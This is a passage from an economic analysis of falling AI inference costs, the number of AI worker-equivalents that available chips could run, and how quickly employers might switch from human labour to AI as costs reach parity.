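| Gundlach and colleagues | Completing a benchmark with a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Roodman and Bye | The cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Zhu | A token of constant quality, across all models on sale | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |

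The last column is arithmetic and assumes a constant rate. Zhu's estimate covers the whole market, including models that few people would choose. The studies that find faster falls follow the cheapest models, as a sensible buyer would. But this explains only part of the gap, because the lowest token price among Zhu's better models also fell slowly, by 37% to 57% a year depending on the quality required. The choice of models also matters a great deal. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a simpler version of the index fell about sevenfold in a year, and about 21-fold when it gave more weight to the most-used models.

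The quality scale is another source of uncertainty, because some benchmark questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Of the nine benchmarks Zhu could check for this, six behaved differently for newer models, as they would if questions had leaked. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under the simplest treatment of the data it reduced the estimated price decline from 59% a year to 32%. The newer models still looked about as far ahead of the old ones, but a given gain in quality now went with a price difference only about half as large, so the improvement counted for less in the estimate. The other estimates also rely on benchmarks, so leaked questions could have made them too high as well. In its reply to Ord, Epoch similarly noted that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest.

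Employers care most about the cost of finished work, but the evidence on that is poor. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling, but the November version withdraws this result. The price appears to rise by about 36% a year, rise by 120% or fall by 38%, depending on when the measurement starts, and all three estimates are compatible with no change. The main problem is that the data include only one count of each model's tokens per task, from summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the cheapest routes, so they can't confirm or refute Epoch's 13-fold figure.

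Finished work also includes costs that don't fall with the price of computation. Suppose the ten-hour job that costs $1,000 when a person does it initially takes an AI $10,000 of computation, plus $200 for two hours of a person's time to check the result. If computation becomes a hundred times cheaper, the AI's total cost falls to $300, so the cost ratio is 0.3 instead of the 0.1 it would be without checking. Even free computation would only lower the ratio to 0.2. A 13-fold fall in the cost of answering test questions can therefore mean a much smaller fall in the cost of replacing someone's work.

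### Whether the cost falls in steps

The cost of getting a given result from AI is the price of the cheapest model that can produce it. This cost falls in steps, when someone releases a cheaper model that is good enough or cuts the price of an existing one. A deployment overhang depends on how large those steps are. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, a suitable new model every quarter would mean steps of a little under twofold. With only one such model a year, the whole 13-fold fall would happen on a single day.

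Zhu's data show the steps clearly across the whole market. Models already on sale got only about 7% cheaper each year, and nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more for a similar price. Half of the 18-month decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller versions of GPT-5 entered the data. There was no clear decline between January and July 2026.

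Even the largest of these steps lowered the index by only about 21%, far too little to make a scarce system plentiful. But the index averages hundreds of models, so it doesn't show how the cost of any one ability changes. In Epoch's study, as DonanımHaber describes it, the cost fell steadily on some tests, while on others it stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

The price in one of Epoch's examples fell much faster than the average. Tabarrok (2026) highlights this example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. In January 2025, a version of o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, at about $0.30 a question. In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. The price fell roughly 725-fold in under 18 months, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

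Part of the difference may come from a single price cut. An investor's blog post, *There's not enough AI*, lists Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens from 30 July 2026, after OpenAI cut the price by 80%. That cut made the same model five times cheaper. If Epoch's figure uses the reduced price, the fall before the cut was about 145-fold.

The cost of solving ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, has fallen even further. The $3,000 a task for o3's most expensive setting was what OpenAI spent on this test in 2024, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a task. On these figures, the cost fell by a factor of nearly 6,000 in less than two years. But o3 had no public price at the time, so the $3,000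 is only an estimate. It was also the cost of running a model at its limit, where Ord's curves are flat and the last few points cost the most. A slightly lower score would probably have cost far less in 2024, and the fall from that price would have been smaller. We also can't tell from two prices whether the cost came down in one jump or many.

More recently, Anthropic released an expensive model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026 and a cheaper one, Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 performs like Fable 5.1 on a good part of the work. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, less than its predecessor, Opus 5. If Anthropic is right, that part of the work required the more expensive model for no more than three weeks after Fable 5.1's public release.

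This is a company's claim about its own product, and it covers a good part of the work rather than all of it. Suppose Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on 90% of an engineer's tasks, and the job can't go ahead without the other 10%. The employer still needs the more expensive model or the engineer for those remaining tasks. The employer saves money on the 90%, but the cost of automating the whole job has fallen by less than the new price suggests.

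OpenAI's Sol line also became cheaper in 2026. In July, the list price of GPT-5.6 Sol was $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. In November, *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) used rates of $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol. The price of output fell by two-thirds in about four months, though a buyer would save nothing on output if the newer model used three times as many tokens. According to the newsletter The Signal (2026), OpenAI claimed in August that the cost per completed task had fallen 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. That would be a better measure of a buyer's costs than a price list, but the figure comes from the seller and covers only one benchmark.

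Steps of this size could produce a deployment overhang if employers were waiting for the price to cross a threshold and the chips were available. A fivefold price cut can take a system from three times a worker's wage to 60% of it in a day. The same cut to a system that already costs 1% of the wage probably wouldn't change many hiring decisions. Most of the measured falls are of this second kind, because they are for short exam questions that AI had been answering cheaply for some time.

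### What makes the cost fall

The price of having AI do a task is the product of four things:

price per task = tokens per task × computation per token × cost of computation × markup

The markup is the price divided by the seller's cost. Developers can lower the first two by improving the software, better chips lower the third, and competition can lower the fourth. A buyer sees the same fall in price in each case, but the number of instances the world can run may change a lot or not at all.

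Tokens per task can fall because models learn to reason more concisely. Epoch's reply to Ord gives the example of Anthropic making Claude's reasoning much shorter between two versions of Sonnet. Users also have some control over the cost per task. *Same Context, Different Agents* (October 2026) compared ways of setting up AI agents to work with data. Splitting the work between several agents multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models. The choice of model made an even bigger difference. With the basic setup, GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task and an open model called GLM cost $0.055, though their work may not have been equally good.

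A model with cheaper tokens can also cost more to use. The market-research company AlphaSense tested a range of models on 246 tasks, and The Signal reports that the expensive American models finished complex work for less money than the cheap Chinese ones because they needed fewer steps.

Developers reduce the computation per token by getting the same ability from a smaller model, most obviously through distillation. Other methods keep the model the same size. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Epoch expects distillation to reach a limit eventually, because a model below some size probably can't be a good general agent however well it is trained. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, so an employer who switches to one may find it fails on unusual cases.

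Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out how much each source of the price decline contributes. They looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sellers of these models compete with each other, so their prices should stay close to cost. Their price decline therefore mostly reflects better technology, and the extra decline among closed models gives an estimate of shrinking markups. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, the largest of the three contributions. This figure includes distillation and better training data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. However, the price of closed models with middling science scores dropped suddenly while the price of similar open models did not, which hints at competition.

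Some price changes have little to do with technology. The Signal reports that Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half price until the end of December 2026, and that DeepSeek began charging twice as much for V4-Pro at busy times of day. Businesses can also pay less by choosing cheaper models. According to data from the payments company Ramp, reported by Fortune (2026), the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. This may be partly because they were moving away from the best models, whose share of usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September. Switching to a weaker model lowers a company's bill, but the cost of doing the stronger model's work may not have changed.

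Hardware can become more expensive while AI gets cheaper. The Signal reports that in August 2026 server makers were raising the price of Nvidia's newest systems by about 17%, to around $8 million for a rack of 72 processors. Better chips may still do more work per dollar after such a rise, but companies have to manufacture and install them first, whereas better algorithms can run on chips already in use.

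If better algorithms cut the compute needed to run a system a hundredfold, chips that ran a thousand instances can run a hundred thousand. If the developer instead improves the algorithms tenfold and cuts its markup tenfold, the price falls by the same amount, but the chips can run only ten thousand instances. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold annual improvement to algorithms. At that rate, the original chips could run three thousand instances after a year, even if the price had fallen five- or tenfold.

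## How many instances can run as the cost falls

To find out how many AI workers a stock of chips can provide, divide the computation available by the amount each worker needs:

human-equivalents running = computation available / computation per human-equivalent

If a developer has a million chips for its human-level system, and the system needs 50 chips to do one person's job, the developer can run the equivalent of 20,000 workers. If better software cuts that to 10 chips, the same million chips can run the equivalent of 100,000.

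This formula doesn't include prices. If the developer cuts its price only by accepting a smaller markup, customers will probably want more work done, but the chips can still run only 20,000 human-equivalents, so the developer has to turn customers away or limit how much each can use. Higher chip rents make the system more expensive to run but don't change the number of chips.

### Greenblatt's estimate

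In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many AI workers there would be when AI first matched top human experts. Earlier estimates, including Karnofsky's, were in the tens or hundreds of millions. Writing after OpenAI announced o3, Greenblatt supposed that the first such system would use a lot of inference compute and cost ten times as much as a human expert.

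He did the sum in dollars. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computation in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. If that tripled every year, it would reach about $15 million an hour after three years. With human experts at $300 an hour, the AI would cost $3,000 for the same amount of work, so $15 million would buy 5,000 hours of expert work every hour. The AI runs day and night, which gives it about four hours for every hour that a person works:

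$15 million / ($300 × 10) × 4 = 20,000 human-equivalents

So far, spending has grown about as fast as he assumed. Two years of tripling from $5 billion gives $45 billion, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026. That $50 billion comes to $5.7 million an hour, enough for about 7,600 human-equivalents at ten times the expert's cost. Actual spending may differ, since CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company's spending surged in the second half of the year.

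The $15 million an hour that Greenblatt expected for 2027 looks harder to reach. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that OpenAI plans to spend about $856 billion on computing from 2026 to 2030. If it spends $50 billion in 2026 and spending grows at a steady rate, that rate must be about 65% a year to reach the total. The 2027 budget would then be roughly $82 billion, or about $9.4 million an hour, enough for 12,500 human-equivalents.

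The assumed wage also matters, because Greenblatt set the AI's cost as a multiple of it. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, a ratio of 10 means the AI costs $1,200 for an hour's work, and Greenblatt's $15 million would pay for 50,000 human-equivalents instead of 20,000.

Estimates for existing models are far larger. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* concluded that in late 2025 OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch combined two methods, both based on its estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which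 gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch also mentions an older approach, which assumes that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain performs and gives about 100,000 workers.

These 7 million workers can do only the tasks GPT-5 can do, at a cost of $1 to $10 for an hour's work that might earn an engineer $50 to $100. Greenblatt's workers can replace a top expert and cost ten times as much as one. Both estimates use the same formula but assume very different amounts of computation per worker. The blogger caseymilkweed estimated in *Compute as People* that half an hour on an H100, an Nvidia processor, does as much as an hour of expert labour on tasks that models already solve. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, Greenblatt's $3,000 pays for 1,000 hours on it, which is 2,000 times the half hour in caseymilkweed's estimate.

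### From 20,000 to 20 million

Suppose no chips are ever added to those that run Greenblatt's first 20,000 human-equivalents, and that chip rents and the developer's markup stay the same. Efficiency improvements then reduce the cost of each human-equivalent and increase the number running by the same factor. The table compares the 20-fold yearly improvement Greenblatt considered with a fivefold one.

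| Cost of AI relative to a person | Human-equivalents running | Time at 20-fold a year | Time at 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 20,000 | Start | Start |
| 2 times | 100,000 | 6 months | 12 months |
| The same | 200,000 | 9 months | 17 months |
| A tenth | 2 million | 18 months | 34 months |
| A hundredth | 20 million | 2.3 years | 4.3 years |

The developer can run 20,000 human-equivalents at the start and 200,000 at cost parity. Going from 200,000 to 20 million takes about twice as long as reaching parity did. Even 20 million is only about 2% of the billion knowledge workers that caseymilkweed counts worldwide. But the initial 20,000 is already a lot for some purposes, since Epoch puts the combined staff of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000.

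Greenblatt based the 20-fold rate on GPT-4o mini, which was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and was trained roughly a year and a half later. He acknowledged that he had picked a striking example, but expected AI to speed up research enough to make up for this. He also compared prices to customers, so lower markups may account for some of the fall. At the threefold annual improvement that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, the same path would take more than six years.

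If a developer finds a way to run the system on a fifth of the computation as soon as it is built, the number of instances that can run at once rises from 20,000 to 100,000. That is about six months of progress at the 20-fold rate. The work still costs twice as much as a person's, so few employers would want it. If the same improvement came when the system already cost the same as a person, the number of instances would rise from 200,000 to a million and the cost would fall from $300 to $60 an hour. Many employers would want the system at that price, and the deployment overhang could be as large as 800,000 human-equivalents.

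Greenblatt expected the scarcity to be short. A commenter asked how long it would last, and suggested that if accelerated research cut costs hugely after only three months, the strategic outcome would be much the same as with no scarcity. Greenblatt answered that "3 months (or less) seems plausible", but he thought the outcome would differ because, once costs fell, developers might be able to run substantially superhuman systems for what the expert-level ones had cost.

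At Greenblatt's yearly rates, reaching a million instances would take much longer than three months. At 20-fold a year, the 20,000 would grow to about 42,000 in three months. At 50-fold a year, the other rate he tried, there would be 53,000 after three months and a million only after a full year. Reaching a million in three months would take a 50-fold improvement in that time, or more than six-million-fold a year if it continued. The three-month estimate therefore depends on AI researchers making their own successors cheaper faster than anything in the price data. Greenblatt allowed for this, if a shortage of computation didn't hold the research back.

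### More chips, and different work for them

The stock of chips also grows. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size is growing 3.4-fold a year, as companies install more chips and the chips get better. If efficiency also improves 20-fold a year, the number of human-equivalents grows 68-fold a year and reaches 20 million in about 20 months instead of 28. If efficiency improves fivefold a year, reaching 20 million takes 29 months instead of 52. These times are slightly too short, because estimates of how fast costs fall usually include some of the same improvement in chips.

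If the stock of chips grows, developers can run a given number of AI workers while each one is still relatively expensive. In the slower case, an AI worker costs about a fifth as much as a person when 20 million are running, compared with a hundredth if the stock of chips is fixed. The stock also grows gradually. At 3.4-fold a year, it takes 16 months to increase fivefold, while a developer can install more efficient software on all its machines much faster.

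Developers can also use new chips to train better models, which then need less computation per human-equivalent. In a simple economic model by Epoch AI, output is roughly proportional to the computation used to run the AI multiplied by the computation used to train it. Doubling both quadruples output, because twice as many copies each do twice as much work. The relationship holds only over a limited range, and Epoch is unsure of its exact strength. But it implies that a developer who moves chips from training to running more workers today will see costs fall less later.

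The type of work also affects how many workers a chip can run. In its analysis of the compute crunch, Epoch considered 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, all running the open model Kimi K2.6. They could generate about 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of text and asked for 1,000 in reply. If each request contained 128,000 tokens of text, they could generate only 500 million a second, a fortieth as many.

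This happens because the chips have to read all the text before they can answer, then keep a record of it in memory that they consult for each new token. They also have to fetch the model from memory each time, but one fetch can serve many users. With requests of 8,000 tokens, a rack of 72 chips produces more total output as users are added, up to about 870 at once. With 25,000 tokens, the limit is about 130. An AI engineer that has to process a large program may therefore need far more computation than one that answers short questions. At Greenblatt's rate of 20-fold per year, a fortyfold difference equals almost 15 months of progress.

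### Chips that are already busy

Greenblatt assumes that the new system gets all of the company's computation. But the chips are already running weaker models, training new ones and carrying out experiments, so the company would have to take them off that work. Epoch estimates that OpenAI divided its computation roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. If the new system got only the customers' half, the 7,600 human-equivalents estimated for 2026 would fall to 3,800, and the company would have to stop serving about a billion users to run even that many.

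A developer may want to use much less than half of its computation to run copies. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading company runs about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027 on 6% of its computation. Another 35% goes to experiments and 20% to generating training data. Since the copies think 50 times as fast as people and don't sleep, they amount to about 210 million human-equivalents. That is 10,000 times Greenblatt's figure, even with only 6% of the company's computation, because AI 2027 assumes enormous gains in efficiency first. The same share of Greenblatt's computation would run only 1,200 human-equivalents.

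Developers might not run 20,000 experts even if they could. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that experiments limit research, and that computation for AI researchers has to come out of the budget for experiments. It concludes that an AI whose ideas were only as good as the best human researcher's would not be worth running at all. Greenblatt also pointed out that when the first expert-level AI arrives, it might be better to use less inference on each task and complete more tasks.

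The developer has more reason to move chips to the new system as its cost falls. Suppose an employer could hire a person to do a piece of work for $300. If the system costs ten times as much as a person, the same work takes $3,000 of chip time, and almost any existing use of the chips is more profitable. If it costs a tenth as much, the work takes $30 of chip time, and the developer can outbid most other users for chips or take them from its own less profitable products.

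The number of workers may therefore rise faster around parity than the table suggests. Suppose the developer gives the new system 5% of its chips while the system costs more than a person, and those chips run 10,000 human-equivalents at parity. If the developer then raises that share to 50%, the number rises to 100,000 with no improvement in the software. This has the same effect as nine months of progress at the 20-fold rate, and a company that already owns or rents the chips could do it quickly.

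A developer could run more instances by renting chips from others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100s and estimates that OpenAI used only a little over a tenth of it at the end of 2025. Taking over everyone else's chips would multiply OpenAI's computing power almost tenfold. But other companies are using those chips, often under contracts that last for years, and even flexible contracts take time to end. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese news report, SpaceX lets Anthropic and Google cancel their computing contracts on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

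### Rising rents and falling token prices

Epoch found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, or roughly three times as fast as the capacity to produce them. It estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. That was still within the range the world's Blackwell chips could supply, except perhaps for work with very long texts. The estimates are rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are. If these trends continue, Epoch expects large models to become more expensive to use. People with especially valuable work, such as coding, would keep using them, and everyone else would switch to smaller models. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times.

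Shortages like this can keep the price of AI labour high long after its cost has fallen. Suppose the system's computation costs $30 an hour at ordinary rents, a tenth of the expert's wage, and the available chips can run 2 million human-equivalents. If employers would take 5 million at just under $300 an hour, the seller has no reason to charge $30. It can't charge much more than $300 either, unless the AI is faster or better than a person, because employers would hire people instead. The price would therefore stay near the wage until there were enough AI workers to meet demand at that price. If several sellers compete for the same chips, much of the profit goes to the chip owners as higher rent.

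To someone watching only the price, AI would reach parity and then seem to stop getting cheaper, even though capacity could be growing many times over. The eventual fall in price could be much steeper than the fall in cost that made it possible. But there would be little deployment overhang during the shortage, because buyers would put every available instance to work.

Chip rents rose for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents were up 40%, after a surge in demand for Anthropic's models and for open models led to a rush for GPUs. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by about 30% in June, and Amazon raised some of its own by about 20% in July, according to 潘's *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*, a Chinese report based on The Information's coverage. Providers were also thought to be favouring large customers, so a small company might have been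 unable to get more computation even at the advertised price.

In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that token prices had nevertheless fallen nearly 60% since May. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), she also said that customers were renewing rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips at up to twice the original rate, and that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction. If rent rises by 60% while the token price falls by 60%, each hour of chip time has to produce four times as many tokens to keep the same profit margin. This is only a rough indication of efficiency, because the B300 came out before May, customers may have switched to smaller models, and Kress had an interest in showing that even old chips were valuable. But her figures do show that AI can keep getting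 cheaper during a chip shortage, though the shortage may slow the fall.

The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the rent for a B300 then fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 to $7.19 in late November, still above the $4.55 of a year earlier. Part of the reason was that on 16 November the United States announced licensing rules for overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* describes sellers looking for new users for thousands of B300s. The rules can't explain the whole fall, because rents had already started to drop in October.

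By the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply". An executive at a company that runs models for others said some multi-year rental rates had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks, according to NOWnews. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes AI start-ups quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still thought the world had built far too little computing capacity. Most deals for chips are private long-term contracts, so a few weeks of public prices aren't enough to tell whether he is right.

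Chips were also scarce in China while sellers elsewhere had too many. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a B300 rack sold for about $600,000 internationally and $2.8 million in China. A Chinese developer with a human-level system might be unable to run many copies even while chips went unsold in Singapore.

The spare chips could run few instances of a system that was still expensive. Suppose 10,000 B300s were idle and each could do the work of five H100s. Together they would equal 50,000 H100s, or 0.25% of the world's stock and about 3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If the system cost ten times as much as the expert, they could run roughly 200 human-equivalents. If it needed a thousandth of that computation, the same chips could run 200,000.

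## What happens when AI becomes cheaper than human labour

Even when there are enough chips, AI deployment also depends on demand from employers. Few employers will want an AI engineer that costs twice as much as a human one, but most have a reason to switch if it costs half as much. A smooth fall in cost can therefore cause a sudden switch to AI if a lot of work becomes worth automating at about the same price.

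### Two invented economies

Imagine an economy in which every job pays $50 an hour, and an AI system that can do all of them for $1,000 an hour. The system's cost falls tenfold a year, or about 17% a month. After 15 months it costs $56 an hour and no employer has replaced anyone. A month later it costs $46, and every employer can save money by switching.

In a second economy, an hour's work is worth between $10 and $1,000, and each time the AI's cost halves, the same amount of extra work becomes worth automating. Employers automate the best-paid work first, because AI becomes cheaper than people there first. Another 4% of the work becomes worth automating each month, so the full switch to AI takes two years. By the month the first economy switches, the second has already automated two-thirds of its work.

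The time from the first job to the last depends on the range of values and how fast the cost falls:

years = log(highest value / lowest value) / log(number of times cheaper each year)

If the cost of AI labour fell tenfold a year, it would cross a 100-fold range of wages in two years. If it fell 40% a year, as Zhu estimated for token prices, it would take nine. If most jobs paid between $15 and $100 an hour, a cost falling tenfold a year would cross that range in ten months, so an economy with quite varied wages could still change quickly. Large price cuts would make the change less even. A fivefold cut could make 35% of the work in the second economy worth automating in a single day.

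The AI's cost also varies from job to job, because some work needs much more computation. If that cost varied 100-fold, the first economy would take two years to switch, even though every job pays the same. If better-paid work needed proportionally more computation, AI would match the cost of human labour in every job in the second economy on the same day. A sudden switch therefore requires many jobs to have a similar ratio of AI cost to wages.

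### When each firm has to build its own system

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how widely these ratios varied for computer vision (software that interprets images). They identified 414 tasks in American businesses that the software might do. They asked people who knew the work how accurate the software had to be, then estimated the cost of building and running a system that accurate. At the prices of the time, automation would have saved firms money on only 23% of this work, measured by wages.

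One example is a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, but a custom vision system would cost $1.765 million to set up and $243,000 a year to maintain. The processor to run it rented for 34 cents an hour, so the computation was already far cheaper than a baker, but the full system would still cost the bakery much more than it saved.

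Some tasks weren't worth automating even with a $1,000 system, while others would have justified spending more than $100 million. A system whose cost halved every year would take about 17 years to fall from $100 million to $1,000. In Svanberg and colleagues' simulation of this rate of decline, automation removes 6% to 8% of the pay for vision tasks in each of the peak years, and people are still cheaper for some of the work in 2042. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the same team, describes an initial burst as firms automate whatever is already worth automating, then a slower expansion as costs fall or someone finds a better way to sell the technology.

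The change is gradual in large part because each firm has to pay for its own system. If a single system could do a task for the whole American economy, the share worth automating would rise from 23% to 88%. A general AI model that needs little customisation is closer to that case. The five bakers spend about 600 hours a year checking ingredients. If the bakery could buy the same work from a general system for $5 an hour, it would pay $3,000 and save $11,000, with no engineering project. Selling AI by the hour would make the real economy more like the first invented economy, because small firms would reach parity at about the same time as large ones.

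Svanberg and colleagues doubted that shared systems would spread so easily. Firms may refuse to hand over the data a system needs to learn their particular work, and signing up thousands of businesses is slow and expensive. They expected language models to need less customisation than vision systems, but a model still has to learn about a company's products and customers.

Firms can also automate part of a task. In a later study by some of the same researchers, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) modelled firms that choose how accurate a vision system to buy. The last few points of accuracy are very expensive, so it is often cheapest to automate the easy part and keep people for the rest. They estimated that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks goes to work that is worth automating for individual firms, mostly in this partial way, and argued that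 this split between people and AI could last indefinitely.

Partial automation makes the switch from human labour to AI more gradual. An employer with 100 inspectors might keep 60 after one fall in cost and 40 after the next, instead of replacing them all at once. But Li and colleagues found that if one system were shared across the economy, firms would buy better systems that did most of the task and leave only a small remainder to people.

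### Task by task or in waves

Employers can't switch to AI at any price until it can do the work, so a sudden gain in ability could also cause a sudden switch. In METR's tests of AI agents, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, and the length of task that agents can manage grows quickly. This suggests that a task can go from nearly impossible to fairly easy within a short time.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for the same pattern in a much wider range of work. They gave 41 models text-based tasks drawn from more than 6,000 entries in the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and collected over 60,000 ratings from people experienced in the work. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose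 from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Making a task ten times as long lowered a 60% success rate by less than 7 percentage points. The decline in METR's data was about four times as steep. Mertens and colleagues call METR's pattern a "crashing wave" and their own a "rising tide", and conclude that AI is unlikely to overtake workers suddenly.

At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured, a worker would see AI take almost eight years to go from 20% to 80% success on one of their tasks. It would take about two years with the same growth in task length but METR's steeper decline in success as tasks get longer.

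The two patterns differ much less if employers require a fixed success rate before handing over a task. Whatever rate they chose, the length of task that the models could complete at that rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is close to METR's faster estimates. A 100-hour task is about ten doublings longer than a six-minute one, so the models would reach the required rate on it a little over two years later under either pattern. They could therefore become good enough at many kinds of work within a few years, even though progress on each task was slow and easy to see.

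If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to do most of the tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario, because growth in computing power may slow. Their tasks were also easier than real work in one respect, since the models received all the necessary information in writing and didn't have to open files, use other software or ask a colleague questions. The study leaves out cost, so we can't use it to estimate when employers would save money by using the models.

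### What builds up while AI is expensive

Demand can accumulate while AI is scarce. Suppose a bank has 10,000 old programs it would like to rewrite. Each new version is worth $5,000 to the bank but would cost $20,000 to produce with AI. If the price falls to $4,000, the bank can order all 10,000 at once, causing a temporary surge on top of ordinary demand. Such a backlog can also grow outside the labour market, because nobody is doing this work now and the bank can start it without dismissing anyone. Other demand disappears if nobody meets it in time, as when a customer with a question gives up and goes elsewhere.

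Employers can use the same period to prepare. A large company might spend $240,000 to run an AI engineer for 200 hours at $1,200 an hour. During the trial, the company connects the system to its code, learns which tasks the system does badly, writes tests to catch mistakes and decides who must approve changes. Most of this preparation also applies to later copies. When the price falls to $60 an hour, the company can go from one AI engineer to 500 much faster than a competitor that has never tried one.

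The people who work with the system may also learn to trust it. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, its programming agent, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. People who distrust an agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions, which may explain some of the difference.

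Anthropic found other signs that habits matter as well as ability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches for which Claude Code worked without stopping grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic's claim of a "deployment overhang", in the sense of an adoption gap, rests partly on this finding.

Firms can do much of the work of adopting human-level AI before it arrives. A company that connects one of today's cheaper, less capable agents to its software can later replace it with a better model. But some experience won't carry over. If the affordable version of a human-level system is a more brittle, distilled model, the company would need to repeat its testing.

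Preparation makes adoption faster and can also make it more sudden. Suppose that employers in the $50-an-hour economy need between zero and three years to get ready, spread evenly across that range. If they all begin when the AI first appears at $1,000 an hour, 44% of them are ready when it becomes cheaper than a person 16 months later. That 44% can switch at once, if there are enough chips, and the rest follow over the next 20 months. If nobody begins until the AI is cheaper than a person, adoption is spread over the following three years. A scarce period of two years would make the initial jump larger, because two-thirds of employers would be ready by the end of it.

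Whether such a jump is orderly depends on how people prepared while the AI was still expensive. A hospital that spent that year comparing the AI's diagnoses with its doctors' would know where to keep a doctor involved. If it only connected the AI to its records, it could expand just as fast but would find the mistakes later. Employers' preparation also does little for the people they might replace. Workers and governments would have to prepare separately, for example by organising retraining, and they may have less reason to act while few people have lost work.

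### Delays that remain when AI is cheap

An AI system that costs less than a human worker may still lack access to a hospital's records or permission to sign a prescription. Mertens and colleagues point out that collecting the information a model needs can be difficult, expensive or restricted by regulation. Some of it may never have been written down. Employees can also resist a system that threatens their jobs, and managers may be reluctant to change a process that works.

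Liability can outweigh a large saving on labour. Suppose a lawyer charges $600 to review a contract and an AI does it for $6. If the AI misses one more serious problem in every thousand contracts than the lawyer would, and each problem costs $500,000, the extra mistakes cost an average of $500 per contract. The saving is then $94 instead of $594. A company that can't estimate the error rate, or can't buy insurance against the errors, may reasonably keep the lawyer.

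Human review adds to the cost of using AI and also limits how much of it a firm can use. If a person takes six minutes to check an hour's worth of AI work, one full-time reviewer can keep up with about ten human-equivalents, and a firm with 20 qualified reviewers can use about 200, however cheap they are. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through its API, and that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. Better models may need less checking, and AI systems can check one another's work. But where the law requires a person's signature, the limit remains until the law changes.

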